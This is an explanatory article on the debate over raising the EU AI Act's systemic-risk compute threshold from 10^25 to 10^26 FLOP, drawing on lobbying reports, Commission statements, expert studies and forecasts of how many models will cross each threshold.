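France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France's interest is clear, since Epoch AI's estimates put Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 above the current threshold but far below 10^26. Germany's interest is less direct, since no German developer is on Epoch's list. Germany may have been thinking of models that its companies hope to train.

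Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so his support is hard to dismiss as lobbying for lighter rules. However, supporting a revision does not imply supporting a threshold of 10^26. Because the Act already allows rebuttal, the experts presumably wanted a version that providers would find easier to use.

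*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. The submission doesn't name its author. It discusses companies' own models as well as platforms that host other companies' models, so it probably came from a cloud company that also develops AI, or from a trade association with such members.

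The submission mainly argues that the 10^25 threshold covers less capable models than legislators originally intended. It accepts compute as the best numerical measure for now, because the amount of training data is a poor indicator of the data's quality and the amount of investment is even less directly related to capabilities. But it argues that providers should be able to use capability tests instead.

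Making the tests optional would favour companies. A provider could choose the tests if its model was large but mediocre, or compute if its model was small but very capable. DeepSeek-V3, which matched larger competitors using about a third of the threshold compute, would still escape the presumption.

The submission also objected to a proposed rule on modified models. Under this rule, if a developer had trained a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, another company could push it over the threshold with a minor change and become the provider of a systemic-risk model. The submission warned that this might discourage companies from making small safety improvements. This is a fair criticism of the counting rule, but the same problem could arise with a threshold of 10^26.

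### What the Commission has said

In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold. He said it should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks. The firm thought raising the threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

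The Commission then planned to brief member states on an update at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader reform of digital rules. The two did stay separate, and the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned under the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

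By February 2026, the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were first on the list. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether it would still do any that year.

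The Commission needs good criteria to designate capable models below the compute threshold, and it would need them more often if it raised the threshold.

In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. He saw the question as an early test of whether the law could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

### The experts' case for 10^26

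Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. One of the four researchers, Lennart Heim, had already defended compute thresholds in work with Leonie Koessler. Another, Jaime Sevilla, directs Epoch AI.

They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In their view, 10^25 FLOP covers too many models, including previous-generation ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The AI Office has limited staff, and a shorter list would let it examine each model properly.

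The study describes three pressures on the figure:

- Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities.
- Society may adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models as a defence, which is a reason to raise it.
- The regulator can assess only so many models, which is also a reason to raise it.

They ask whether the law should show regulators "what is coming down the pipeline" or cover every model at a given level of capability. A higher threshold suits the first aim and a lower one suits the second. They prefer the first and would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would also cover many old models. They would use other rules for capabilities that have become cheap to reproduce.

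The Act's definition is closer to the first aim, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. By that standard, there is a good argument for raising the threshold to 10^26. In December 2023 the largest estimate for any model was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was five times the threshold. By August 2025 the largest was about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4, so a threshold of 10^26 would have restored the original ratio.

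It wouldn't have kept that ratio for long. Erben and colleagues expect the training compute of frontier models to keep growing four- to fivefold each year, so they propose a review every six months. But a delegated act can take six months to enter into force after the Commission adopts it, so a change from one review might not have taken effect when the next began.

Frequent changes would also make planning harder for developers, since a large training run typically takes two to six months. The study suggests that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds.

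### How many models will cross each threshold?

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) provides the most detailed public forecast. It estimates how much compute the world will spend on training and then how many models of each size that compute could produce:

1. The authors take two growth rates for all AI computing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They give the first three times the weight of the second, which produces a central rate of about 4.1-fold.
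2. They assume that training released models takes 40 percent of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running finished models and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest model of each year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent.
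5. They fill each size range with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of models above each figure by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
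| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The median forecasts for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are close to those for 10^25 two years earlier. They put 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028, compared with 23, 45 and 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the forecast is right, raising the threshold tenfold would give the AI Office about two more years before the same number of models exceeded it.

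The authors tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90 percent intervals. They had also used data from those years to build the method, so this test supports it less than a test on new data would. Their forecast of 23 models for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

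Their source includes only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But the number of models subject to duties under the Act could be smaller, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and it isn't clear that video generators count as general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues are much less certain about the total. Their forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

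### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold relative to the largest existing model. If the law covered models with at least a tenth of that model's compute, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals ranging from 6 to 35. If it covered only models with at least about a third of the largest model's compute, the median would be 6 to 8.

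Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest estimate of training compute would give the AI Office a fairly stable workload without repeated decisions about where the threshold should be. But a single company could move the threshold for all the others. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a tenth of the largest estimate was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the current European threshold. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been covered before Grok-3's release but not after it.

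Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could also choose what to disclose, and when, to influence a moving threshold. A relative compute threshold would still miss efficient models. It is also unclear whether the Commission's power to amend the "thresholds" in Article 51 would let it replace a number with a formula.

### Recounting the models

Epoch's June 2025 list gives numerical estimates for 25 models. The table shows how many would remain at higher thresholds, including those exactly at the threshold.

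| Threshold (FLOP) | Models from 2023 | Models from 2024 | Models from early 2025 | Total | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the European threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it. Every model from 2023 and 2024 would fall below it, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Opus 4 could fall below it too, because Epoch's range for its training compute starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

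At a threshold of 5 × 10^25, GPT-4.5 and Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth join them. The other two, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4, have estimates that round to 5.0 × 10^25. The law applies only above the threshold, so they could fall on either side.

These totals leave out Grok 4 and the eight listed models without a compute figure. They can also change when estimates are revised. Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Opus 4, so the count they used must have included another model that the June list puts below 10^26 or gives no figure for.

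### What would each side gain and lose?

If the threshold were raised, the Commission could still designate the most capable models below it, but the burden of proof would shift. At present, the provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has to show that it poses no systemic risk. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to show that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

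Smaller developers would gain the most from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training a model at that level would cost hundreds of millions of euros, at prices consistent with the Commission's estimate for 10^25. Mistral could train a model several times as large as Mistral Large 2 without facing the presumption. Companies that also operate in California would have the same threshold in both places, though the rules for counting compute would differ.

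Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would give the AI Office fewer notifications to handle and more time for each model. The Office would lose early warning about models between 10^25 and 10^26, and it might have to find the important ones itself, which could include models from the biggest companies. GPT-5 was probably below 10^26, so the higher threshold would have left OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 outside the presumption while covering Grok-3, an older model.

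That is a serious argument against raising the figure on its own. A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission also adopted capability benchmarks, as Article 51(3) allows. The JRC's collection of six outside studies, which the European Commission (2025) published in October, includes a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study in the collection, which proposes using the number of people who use a model as a sign of systemic risk. Neither measure can replace compute as an early warning, because both require a finished model.

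The decision also has a deadline for the models of 2023 and 2024, because their transitional period ends on 2 August 2027. If a threshold of 10^26 took effect before then, most of them would lose the presumption before their providers had to carry out the duties. The Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by the beginning of February 2027 to be sure of meeting that date, because the Parliament or the Council could extend its review.
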